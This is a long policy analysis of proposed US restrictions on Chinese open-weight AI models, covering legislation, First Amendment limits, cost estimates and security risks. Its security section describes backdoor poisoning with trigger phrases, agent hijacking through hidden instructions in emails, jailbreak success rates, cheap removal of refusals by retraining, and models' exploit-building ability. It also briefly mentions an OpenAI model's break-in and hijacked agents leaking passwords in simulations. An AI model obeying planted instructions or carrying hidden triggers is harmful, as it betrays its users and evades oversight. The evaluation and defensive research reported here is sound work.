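| House committees' ban | Federal systems and contract work, high-risk infrastructure functions | Recommended, November 2026 |

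The No Adversarial AI Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea unless Congress and the White House budget office approved. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which advises on supply-chain risks, would keep a database of such AI. Representatives Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the bill in June 2025, and its last recorded step was referral to committee the same day, according to wtfvote.us' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025).

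In July 2026 Cotton asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to ban agencies and contractors from using the models. He wrote that companies that do business with the government "should never jeopardize our security for higher profits", according to the news site Semafor. The reported proposal does not specify whether the ban would cover a contractor's whole business, as Section 889 does, or only its government work. If it covered the whole business, a company such as DoorDash would have to stop using Chinese models before it could sell anything to the government.

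The Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, restricts what people may export to listed companies. In 2025 the department considered adding several Chinese AI labs, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Axios. A listing would not stop Americans from downloading the labs' published weights, because downloading is not exporting, so the article overstates the effect when it describes the step as effectively blocking American access to the labs' technology. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list, yet the committees complain that anyone can download its newest model. A listing could still hurt a lab by cutting off its chips, as American sanctions did to Huawei.

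In November 2026, the Commerce Department acted to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies based in China. The rule restricts Chinese developers' access to computing power but does not restrict American users of their models.

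The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources described this as a way to discourage their use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The Chinese embassy replied that China opposes the politicisation of trade and technology.

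The House committees made 12 recommendations. Besides the bans in the table, which would include a narrow waiver process, they want an American open-weight programme, systematic tests of Chinese models, a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would add an AI bill of materials to the Pentagon's contracting rules through the fiscal 2027 defence bill.

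### Can the government bar published weights?

The US government has wide freedom to choose its own software. Kaspersky and Huawei sued over the laws that barred their products from federal use, arguing that Congress had punished them by name without a trial. Kaspersky lost on appeal in 2018, and Huawei lost in a Texas federal court in 2020. A ban on private use of published model weights would be harder to defend.

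The law that the government would use to ban Chinese models may not cover model weights. The Commerce Department's Kaspersky ban rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. Congress exempted "information or informational materials" from that power. In 2020 federal judges relied largely on the exemption when they blocked the Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok downloads. A company that shares weights could claim the same protection, but the government could argue that weights are working software, like Kaspersky's. Congress can avoid the dispute by passing a new statute, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

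A new statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make people send a written request before receiving communist publications from abroad. Critics of a ban can draw on both rulings to argue that researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and that Americans have a right to receive what foreigners publish.

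The comparison with source code is imperfect because nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights as a programmer reads code. Courts also treat code differently from a pamphlet because code makes computers do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Such a rule must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, without restricting much more speech than necessary. American courts do not appear to have settled whether weights count as speech.

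The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court relied on the danger that China would collect data on 170 million American users. The same reasoning would support a ban on a Chinese developer's own chatbot or API. It offers little support for a ban on model weights that run on American servers, because the developer receives no data from them.

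To ban those weights, the government would need another reason, such as evidence of hidden flaws. Censorship is one of the committees' main complaints about Chinese models, but it is among the weakest legal grounds for banning them. A rule that excluded models because their answers favour the Communist Party would depend on the content of speech, and courts apply their strictest test to such rules.

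The First Amendment argument has limits too. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so an American researcher, company or website would have to bring the case. The argument is also weaker for using a model than for publishing or downloading one. A rule that stopped an electricity company from running a Chinese model in its control room, for example, would regulate how the company operates, and researchers could still download and criticise the model.

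Contract conditions fall between these cases. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving American aid money adopt a policy against prostitution, because it governed what they said outside the funded programme. A contractor might use that ruling to challenge a ban covering its entire business, though its free-expression claim would be much weaker than the aid groups' if it used the model to answer customers' questions about deliveries. Section 1532 largely avoids the problem by covering only work on the contract.

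Even a lawful ban would be hard to enforce. The Commerce Department could make Kaspersky's software nearly useless by stopping its updates. Ordering Hugging Face to delete a model would remove the easiest source, but companies could keep running copies they had already downloaded, and websites in other countries could still offer the file.

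## What excluding Chinese AI models would cost

An American company that had to give up a Chinese AI model might pay ten times as much for the same work if it switched to a leading closed model, whose developer keeps the weights and sells access. It might pay hardly more than before if it switched to another model it could download. The best-known estimate of the cost to the whole country, $3 billion to $12 billion a year, depends heavily on which kind of model companies would switch to and on a guess about how much Americans use Chinese models.

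A ban on Chinese models would impose the same kinds of costs as the telecom bans (removal, higher prices, delay and compliance), but in different proportions. Most of the removal cost would come from rebuilding and testing the software around the replacement model, since the old model is just a file to delete. Higher prices would probably be the largest cost, because companies chose these models mainly for their low prices. Delay would add costs if the deadline arrived before the new system worked. Compliance costs would depend, as they did under Section 889, on how many firms the government required to search for banned technology. Firms would also pay lawyers until the government settled which derivative models the ban covered.

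### What "60 to 90 per cent cheaper" means

Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than American ones, according to Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*. Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%*, gives the same range. A company leaving a Chinese model faces that discount in reverse. If the discount is x, the replacement costs 1 / (1 − x) times as much:

1 / (1 − 0.60) = 2.5

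1 / (1 − 0.90) = 10

So a company that now spends $100,000 a year would spend between $250,000 and $1 million. The higher bill is four times the lower one, even though the discounts behind them sound close.

Prices of individual models differ even more. In August 2026, Minevich put DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5, about 36 times as much. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro cost about a twelfth as much as GPT-5.5. For output tokens, which cost more, Fortune (2026) compared $3.48 per million for V4 Pro with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. These are list prices, and they compare a cheap model with one of the most expensive on sale. A company satisfied with V4 Flash would not need GPT-5.5 to replace it.

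Companies that have switched to Chinese models report savings near the top of the range. Lindy, an AI-assistant start-up, cut its costs by 90 per cent by moving from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Arab News' *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* quotes an unnamed American entrepreneur who saves $400,000 a year by using Qwen. But companies that save a lot have the most reason to talk about it, and the savings are measured against the models they used before, which may not be the ones they would choose now.

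### A formula and an example

The cost of a ban to one firm in its first year is

C = (T − D) × (p₁ − p₀) + V + S

where T is the number of tokens the firm now uses on Chinese models in a year, D the number it would stop using, p₀ the present price, p₁ the replacement's price, V the value of the work it gives up and S the one-off switching cost. In later years S disappears.

V should account for the tasks a firm drops when the price rises. A firm drops a task when it isn't worth the new price, but the task must have been worth at least the old one. The loss on each dropped token is therefore between zero and the full price gap, and economists usually assume half the gap. The firm still bears a cost from the ban, but a smaller one than if it kept all its use at the new price.

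A hypothetical software company uses a Chinese open-weight model, hosted by an American cloud firm, to answer customers' emails. It uses a trillion tokens a year at $0.25 per million, which costs $250,000. A leading closed model costs $2 per million tokens, and a permitted open-weight model costs $0.40. Switching to either would take four engineers three months, at $20,000 a month each. At the closed model's price, the company would stop using AI for tasks such as sorting spam, which make up 30 per cent of the work.

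| | Leading closed model | Permitted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens moved | 700 billion | 1 trillion |
| Higher price | 700,000 × $1.75 = $1,225,000 | 1,000,000 × $0.15 = $150,000 |
| Value of dropped use | 300,000 × $0.875 = $262,500 | none |
| Switching | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| First year | $1,727,500 | $390,000 |
| Each later year | $1,487,500 | $150,000 |

The prices of the Chinese and closed models are close to the 2025 averages for open and closed models on the marketplace OpenRouter, which were $0.23 and $1.86 according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The $0.40 figure is invented. With these numbers, the closed model costs ten times as much as the open one in every year after the first. In the first year, switching accounts for most of the open model's cost.

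How much firms would cut their AI use if prices rose is disputed. OpenRouter's study of its own traffic, *State of AI* (2026), found that a model 10 per cent cheaper than another gets only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. If that held for an eightfold price rise, firms would use only about a tenth fewer tokens. But the study compared different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so it probably understates how much firms would cut back if the same quality of work cost more.

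Start-ups predict a much stronger reaction. Nearly 200 of them told the administration that small developers could not absorb the price of leading models, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The founder Suhail Doshi predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die". A company with a thin margin between what customers pay and what its model costs might well go out of business if it had to pay the price of a closed model. Most would presumably survive paying $0.40 instead of $0.25.

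### How much American companies use Chinese models

Chinese models accounted for about 60 per cent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure reported by eWeek. GuruFocus, a financial data site, estimated 63 per cent for the first week of that month, up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier. Park reports lower figures from a CNBC investigation, with a share of at least 30 per cent in every week since 8 February 2026 and a peak of 46 per cent. The Bloomberg and CNBC figures may differ because they define business customers differently or cover different weeks.

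The Chinese share of AI model use also depends on which models are counted. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that users worldwide sent 127 trillion tokens through OpenRouter between 7 and 13 September. Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion and American models 21.8 trillion. The Chinese share was therefore 48 per cent of all tokens, or 74 per cent of those handled by Chinese and American models.

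OpenRouter's data misses the American models that big companies often buy directly under contract. It also misses some use of Chinese models, such as Airbnb's Qwen models, which run outside any marketplace. On balance the data probably overstates the share of Chinese models, but nobody has measured either gap. Steve Hou of the data firm Silicon Data says that use of Chinese models in the United States is still limited and that a ban would have a small direct effect.

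Even an accurate token share would exaggerate Chinese models' share of spending. Suppose Chinese models handle a share s of all tokens and the others cost r times as much per token. Then the Chinese share of spending is

s / (s + r × (1 − s))

If Chinese models handle 60 per cent of tokens and American models cost 8 times as much per token, Chinese models receive 0.6 / (0.6 + 3.2), or 16 per cent, of spending. At a price ratio of 2.5, they receive 38 per cent. *State of AI* describes the same split in OpenRouter's data, with closed models taking the high-value work and open models the low-cost, high-volume work. So even if the headline that Chinese models handle "60 per cent of American business tokens" is right, American companies may still spend most of their AI budgets on American models, even on OpenRouter.

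A ban's cost depends on how many tokens have to move to other models and what each will cost afterwards. Spending share isn't the right measure either, because the price could rise most for tokens that are cheap now.

### The $12 billion estimate

In the summer of 2026, when the administration was considering a ban, Georgia Tech professor Daniel Yue estimated for the South China Morning Post that OpenRouter's users would pay about $2 billion more a year if they had to abandon Chinese models. Yue extended the estimate to between $3 billion and $12 billion for the whole American economy, depending on how much the country relies on the models. *EUA avaliam banir modelos chineses de IA aberta* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil, repeats the figures and Yue's warning that they are approximations. The calculations behind them do not appear to be public.

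Other published numbers suggest that Yue's $2 billion estimate is a plausible size, but outsiders can't tell which assumptions produced it. Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in September, or about 3,180 trillion a year at that rate. Over that volume, $2 billion is about $0.63 per million tokens. The average prices of closed and open models in 2025 were $1.63 per million tokens apart, which would give $5.2 billion. Yue could have reached $2 billion by counting only American users, if they send a little under 40 per cent of the tokens, or by assuming a cheaper replacement than the average closed model. Volume was also lower when Yue made the estimate.

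The next step is weaker. Yue multiplied the $2 billion by between 1.5 and 6 to get a national cost of $3 billion to $12 billion. OpenRouter's customers would account for two-thirds of that cost at the low end and one-sixth at the high end. Nobody can have measured either share, so the fourfold range fairly reflects the uncertainty, but press reports that quote only "up to $12 billion" omit the low end.

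The choice of replacement could matter more than the multiplier. Suppose Yue assumed that everyone would move to closed models at eight times the price. In the example above, closed models cost $1.75 more than the Chinese models, and permitted open-weight models cost $0.15 more. If firms moved to the open-weight models instead, the $12 billion would fall to about $1 billion a year.

Yue's figures seem to leave out switching costs and any price rise by the remaining suppliers, both of which would raise the total. They also assume a fixed price gap between Chinese and American models, though the gap keeps changing. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, costs nearly as much as mid-range American models, according to Sputnik Brasil, and the venture capital firm Foundation Capital also calls it expensive to run in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. If Chinese developers would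 raise prices or charge licence fees even without a ban, a ban would cost less because buyers would lose smaller savings, just as American sanctions on Huawei reduced the cost of banning its equipment.

The estimate also covers a ban on every American user, whereas the House committees' recommendations now in Congress would not restrict most private users. Some private firms might stop using Chinese models anyway. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) said that a government ban on DeepSeek could influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose.

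### The $24.8 billion estimate

Critics of a ban can also cite a larger number, based on Nagle and Yue's study of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens in that period. Open models performed about 90 per cent as well on release and cost 87 per cent less to run, according to MIT Sloan. Nagle and Yue calculated that average spending would fall by more than 70 per cent if users moved to open models wherever it made sense. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, puts the resulting saving at $24.8 billion for 2025.

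The average prices of $1.86 and $0.23 make closed models about eight times as expensive, which is consistent with "87 per cent less". Summaries of the work often say six times, a figure that may come from a different way of averaging.

The $24.8 billion is what users worldwide could have saved with open models, including American and French ones. Yue's later figure covers only Chinese models and is the extra amount American users would have to pay. A ban could not add the $24.8 billion to anyone's costs, because users were already spending it. It could make some of the saving harder to get, but only where a Chinese model is clearly the best open one, and firms could still get much of that saving with Meta's or Nvidia's models.

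The study also assumed that users could switch models at no cost. Since users did not take the saving, many of them must have seen costs or risks that the calculation leaves out, such as lower quality or the work of switching. Its data are also old for this market. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American labs handled only 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, although their total use was still growing. Many users have evidently gained part of the saving since the study's data were collected.

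### Switching effort

DoorDash told the House committees that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model that it had embedded in a larger system, IANS reported. It said it could stop using most of its other Chinese models more easily.

An embedded model takes longer to replace because engineers have written instructions for it, trained it further on company data, adapted other software to the format of its answers and tested the whole system. A replacement follows the same instructions slightly differently, so they have to repeat much of this work. Replacing a model that only summarises documents may take just a new address in the code and a few days of checks.

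The effort of replacing a vendor's technology depends on how many systems must be changed, not on how much people use them. Once Airbnb's engineers had a tested replacement, they could redirect all traffic from the company's assistant at once. Telecom operators, by contrast, needed a crew for each of their thousands of masts.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The companies' evidence does not suggest that replacing the model in any single system would take several years. If five engineers, each paid $20,000 a month, spend six months replacing an embedded model, the work costs $600,000. At that rate, replacing about 1,700 models would cost $1 billion. The United States could have that many in a few years, but the systems' owners would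 pay, not taxpayers, unless Congress chose to reimburse them, as it did for the Huawei equipment.

A company that upgrades its model regularly has to redo some of this work anyway. DoorDash, for example, replaced its code reviewer's setup in mid-2026 without a ban. If a ban takes effect when a firm was about to move to a newer model, the extra switching cost is small. If it takes effect earlier and the firm can't switch in time, going without the system can cost more than the engineers. A firm with a 30-day deadline and a six-month job would lose its system for five months. If the system saved $150,000 a month, the firm would lose $750,000, more than the replacement cost.

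### Substitutes

In their report of 20 November, the House committees found that the United States had no open-weight model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Eleven days later, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

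Whether such a model is really cheaper depends on what a failure costs. Suppose Opus costs $10 a task and Ergo $1, and someone has to put right every failure at a cost of F. The expected cost per task is then

Opus: 10 + 0.15 × F

Ergo: 1 + 0.35 × F

The two models cost the same when F is $45. Ergo is cheaper if a failed task takes an engineer a few minutes to fix, and Opus is cheaper if it takes an hour. The same calculation applies to any Chinese model that is cheap but weaker than the leading American ones. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, put the Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American systems, according to Quartz (2026).

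Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, according to The Next Web. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, which need about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. That is far more than a single AI chip holds, so most companies would have to rent the model from a cloud provider. A ban on Chinese models would not affect it, but a rule written like the FCC's drone listing, which covers all foreign products, would exclude it too.

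OpenAI published open-weight models in August 2025, and Nvidia released its open-weight Nemotron 3 in March 2026, according to longform.social. But Meta, which did most to popularise such models in America, was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia was the only American company in OpenRouter's top ten, according to Foundation Capital, so few users had chosen American open models while they could still get Chinese ones. This suggests that the American substitutes were worse or less well known at the time, though the ranking predates Ergo.

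Small models may be enough for many jobs. An Nvidia paper found that they could handle most of the routine steps in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several stages, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of leading models. Nvidia sells the chips these models run on and gains when more companies run their own models. Some closed American models are also cheap. In OpenRouter's 2025 data, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.147 per million tokens, less than the average open model, and was among the most used.

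According to ComplexDiscovery, DoorDash's code reviewer sends simple work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Fable 5. The company's tests found that this pair performed better and cost less than its earlier setup of two older Anthropic models. DoorDash changed both models at once, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from Kimi. If Chinese models were banned, DoorDash would need to replace only the model for simple work, where the substitutes are closest.

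Price matters less for companies that run models on their own machines. If Airbnb replaced Qwen with a permitted model of similar size, it would use about the same servers and electricity, so its main costs would be retraining, testing and any loss of quality. Some companies need a model they can run privately, whatever the price of a hosted one. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI model, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. A company that sent the same kind of data to a closed model would give up control of that data.

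### Higher prices for everyone, and who receives them

Chinese models also limit what American suppliers can charge, as the president of Replit, an American coding platform, told Fortune (2026). Without Chinese models, even companies that had never used one could pay more. The British government's Huawei estimate included the same effect.

Suppose Chinese models handle 5 million of every 100 million tokens used in the country and cost $1 per million, while the other 95 million go to models that cost $8 per million. Replacing the Chinese models would add $35 to the bill, and a 5 per cent price rise on the other 95 million tokens would add $38. So if Chinese use is as limited as Hou believes, a small price increase by American suppliers could cost as much as the whole replacement. The size of any increase would depend on how hard the American suppliers compete with one another, and Ergo and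 Nemotron would limit it.

The companies lose this money, but much of it stays in the country, unlike what British operators paid Ericsson and Nokia. An American company that leaves Qwen for a closed model would usually pay an American developer. In the earlier example, the company pays $1.75 more per million tokens. If the closed model costs $0.80 per million tokens to run and the Chinese one costs $0.25, $0.55 of the increase pays for extra computers and power, and the other $1.20 is income for the American supplier. On 700 billion tokens, the country loses $385,000 rather than $1,225,000, plus the costs of switching and of lost use. The higher price therefore hurts a start-up more than the country as a whole, at least until it stops firms from building things.

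The same financial incentives explain some of the lobbying. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter in July against early restrictions, and all of them either buy AI or sell products that are in greater demand when models are cheap. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also spoke in favour of access, although OpenAI would gain customers from a ban. Foundation Capital, which invests in start-ups that buy AI, points out that all sides have an interest.

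One of its partners, Jaya Gupta, argues that a total ban could do more damage by making demand for AI vanish quickly and bringing down data centres built with borrowed money. This is hard to combine with Yue's estimate, since a company that stops using AI does not pay the higher price. Demand would vanish only if most users rejected every permitted substitute.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026, American companies suddenly lost AI models they relied on, though the models were American. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic on 12 June. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) describes it as an export restriction that stopped the company for two weeks. The government then let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain agencies and companies, but Fable 5 was still unavailable on 1 July. OpenAI scaled back the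 launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

On 6 July, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang wrote that the company's code reviewer was sending harder tasks to Fable 5, so the model was back within about three and a half weeks.

What users did in the meantime is poorly documented. TechCentral.ie names Coinbase, Shopify and Lindy as users of Chinese models, but Lindy's stated reason was cost. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told Quartz that after the switch "you could see that cost curve go down". Customers leaving Anthropic after the June directive may have added to the high Chinese shares on OpenRouter in early July, but they did not start the trend. Yicai's 20 straight weeks of Chinese models ahead of American ones began in late April, some six weeks before the directive, and Fortune reported that Chinese companies already had the four most used models in the week of the cut-off.

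Many customers probably fell back on older models. DoorDash's earlier setup, which used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, was still running in early July, so the directive apparently did not cover older Anthropic models. This made the loss milder than it would be under a ban on all Chinese models. The June order also removed the best model rather than the cheapest, so customers got somewhat worse answers instead of larger bills. Companies that expected the models to return had little reason to rebuild their systems.

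The episode shows a risk of replacing Chinese models with closed American ones. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 all at once because it ran on computers they did not control. After the order, a Chinese AI company declared that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". That was advertising, but a company that left Qwen for a closed American model would risk a sudden cut-off as well as paying more, while one that moved to Ergo or Nemotron would not.

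## Which AI security risks a ban would remove

Running a Chinese AI model on American servers already keeps users' text away from the model's developer, which addresses one of the most common objections to these models. A ban would also protect the companies that obeyed it from any flaws that training had left in the weights. It would do very little to stop criminals, because a rule for American companies does not bind someone abroad who downloads the weights or buys access from a reseller.

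The effect also depends on the form of the ban.

| Risk | Block the developer's app and API | Bar the models from federal systems and contract work | Bar American firms from using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data reaching the developer | Removes it | Removes it for government data | Adds little if the app and API are already blocked |
| Hidden behaviour | No effect on downloaded copies | Removes it from government work | Removes it from firms that comply |
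| Insecure code, slanted answers | No effect on downloaded copies | Replaces them with the next model's faults | The same, across the economy |
| Misuse by criminals | Little effect | None | Little effect |
| Dependence on the supplier | Ends the kind that can fail overnight | Ends it for government work | Moves it to other suppliers |

### Data sent to China

DeepSeek's own app sends users' text to servers in China, according to the company's privacy policy, and Chinese law obliges organisations to help the intelligence services. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had also passed users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent ByteDance. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had stopped.

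Blocking the app and the API ends this flow of data. American hosting also ends it, because model weights cannot send data by themselves, and whoever runs the software that uses them controls its network connections.

Data could still leak in two smaller ways. Some developers publish program code alongside the weights, and a company that runs this code without reading it trusts the developer as it would any software vendor. A company may also turn the model into an agent that can send emails or open web pages, and a misbehaving agent could send data out. A firewall that allows connections only to approved addresses would stop most of these leaks.

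### Hidden behaviour, and what an audit can find

A developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation, and then do something harmful. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has done this, but experiments have shown that it is possible. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting 250 documents in the training data could make models of very different sizes respond to a trigger phrase with harmless gibberish.

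Outsiders could plant poisoned documents in public web text, which American developers train on too. A ban on Chinese models would therefore remove the risk that a Chinese developer plants something in its own model, but not the risk from poisoned web text.

Senator Tom Cotton's objection that audits offer little assurance has arithmetic on its side. If a hidden behaviour appears on a share q of ordinary inputs, the chance that n random tests will reveal it is

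P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If one input in a million triggered a hidden behaviour in a model, an auditor who ran 100,000 random tests would have a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it. Airbnb's Qwen models, which handle 120 million tasks a year, would trigger it about 120 times a year. A saboteur could make the behaviour even harder to detect by tying it to a secret phrase, because random tests would almost never include that phrase.

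Defenders of open weights answer that auditors who hold a model's weights can examine the model itself as well as question it. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had only the access an ordinary API customer gets, failed. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that searches a model's files for signs of planted triggers, so it cannot be used on closed models.

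Both results have limits. Anthropic's successful teams also had the training data, which Chinese labs rarely publish. Microsoft tested its scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 has a trillion. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

The British engineers who examined Huawei's equipment struggled to confirm that the code they read matched the software on the network. This check is easier with open weights, because anyone can confirm in minutes that two copies of a model are identical by comparing their checksums, short codes computed from the whole file. But a company that trains the model further has a new file, which needs a new audit.

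Published Chinese weights are safer than a Chinese developer's API because outsiders can inspect them. They aren't necessarily safer than a closed American model, which customers can't inspect, because the American developer has less reason to sabotage its customers. The choice therefore depends on how likely sabotage is, which no test has measured, and how much harm it could do in a given job. A hidden trigger in a spam filter would be a nuisance, but even a remote chance of one might be too much in software that controls a power station.

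### Insecure code, slanted answers and hijacked agents

Ordinary flaws are easier to measure. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike published a test of code written by DeepSeek's R1 model. It gave R1 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations in the surrounding wording, and repeated each prompt five times, for 30,250 prompts in all. Without politically sensitive wording, 19 per cent of the code had severe security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent. R1 also declined 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

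CrowdStrike thought this might not be sabotage, although it looks like it. Training the model to avoid certain subjects may have unintentionally made its work on those subjects worse. A Tibetan exile group might trigger the effect, but an American company that writes delivery software rarely would.

American models write insecure code too. The software security company Veracode tested more than 100 models from many developers in 2025 and found security flaws in 45 per cent of the code samples. Its tasks differed from CrowdStrike's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a company that replaced a Chinese model would still have to check the new model's code.

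The official American tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

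The slant varies with the language. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and found that its answers matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the slant.

In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek declined to answer 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama declined fewer than 3 per cent. Much of this behaviour comes from the models' weights, so hosting them in America does not remove it, but further training can reduce it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects that Chinese censors restrict.

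Censorship matters greatly in a school or a news service but hardly at all in a program that sorts invoices. Agent hijacking is a more general danger. An attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read, to make the agent follow them instead of doing its user's task. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

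Nine months later a different Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of a model from Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. Testers gave agents simulated email, calendars and documents, and used each of these three routes to try to make them carry out four malicious tasks. From 31 publicly known attacks, they picked the one that worked best for each model, task and route, then measured it on new cases. None hijacked GLM-5.2. When the testers then used software that kept refining its attacks on one task, GLM-5.2 withstood them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

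CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to call relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The mixed results for GLM-5.2 are some evidence that the testers were not looking only for flaws. They also show that vulnerability to hijacking differs between models and versions, so banning models by nationality is a crude way to reduce it.

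A more secure model may not be enough. Suppose a hidden instruction succeeds 1 per cent of the time against an American model and 12 per cent of the time against a Chinese one. These rates are invented, and only the 12-fold gap comes from CAISI. If an agent met 50 such instructions a year, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 39.5 per cent with the American model and 99.8 per cent with the Chinese one. Requiring a person to approve every payment or outgoing file would limit the damage with either model.

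### Weak safeguards against misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and users try to get round the refusals with specially worded prompts called "jailbreaks". With one common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests in CAISI's 2025 tests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

GLM-5.2 again did better in 2026, at least when the malice was obvious. CAISI sent it 30 requests about cyberattacks that stated a harmful purpose, and it refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and stated no harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

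Results like these matter less for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. The closed American models also ran with extra filters during the safeguard tests, and someone running GLM-5.2 at home could leave such filters out.

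How much this matters depends on what the models can do. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available points for building exploits, against 57 per cent for Mythos Preview, an American model that Anthropic withheld from general release that spring. UK AISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came next, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It finished the whole attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The simulated company had nobody defending it, so a real one should be harder to break into. On a separate test with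 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

The gap then narrowed quickly. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, an American developer found that the published model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the committees.

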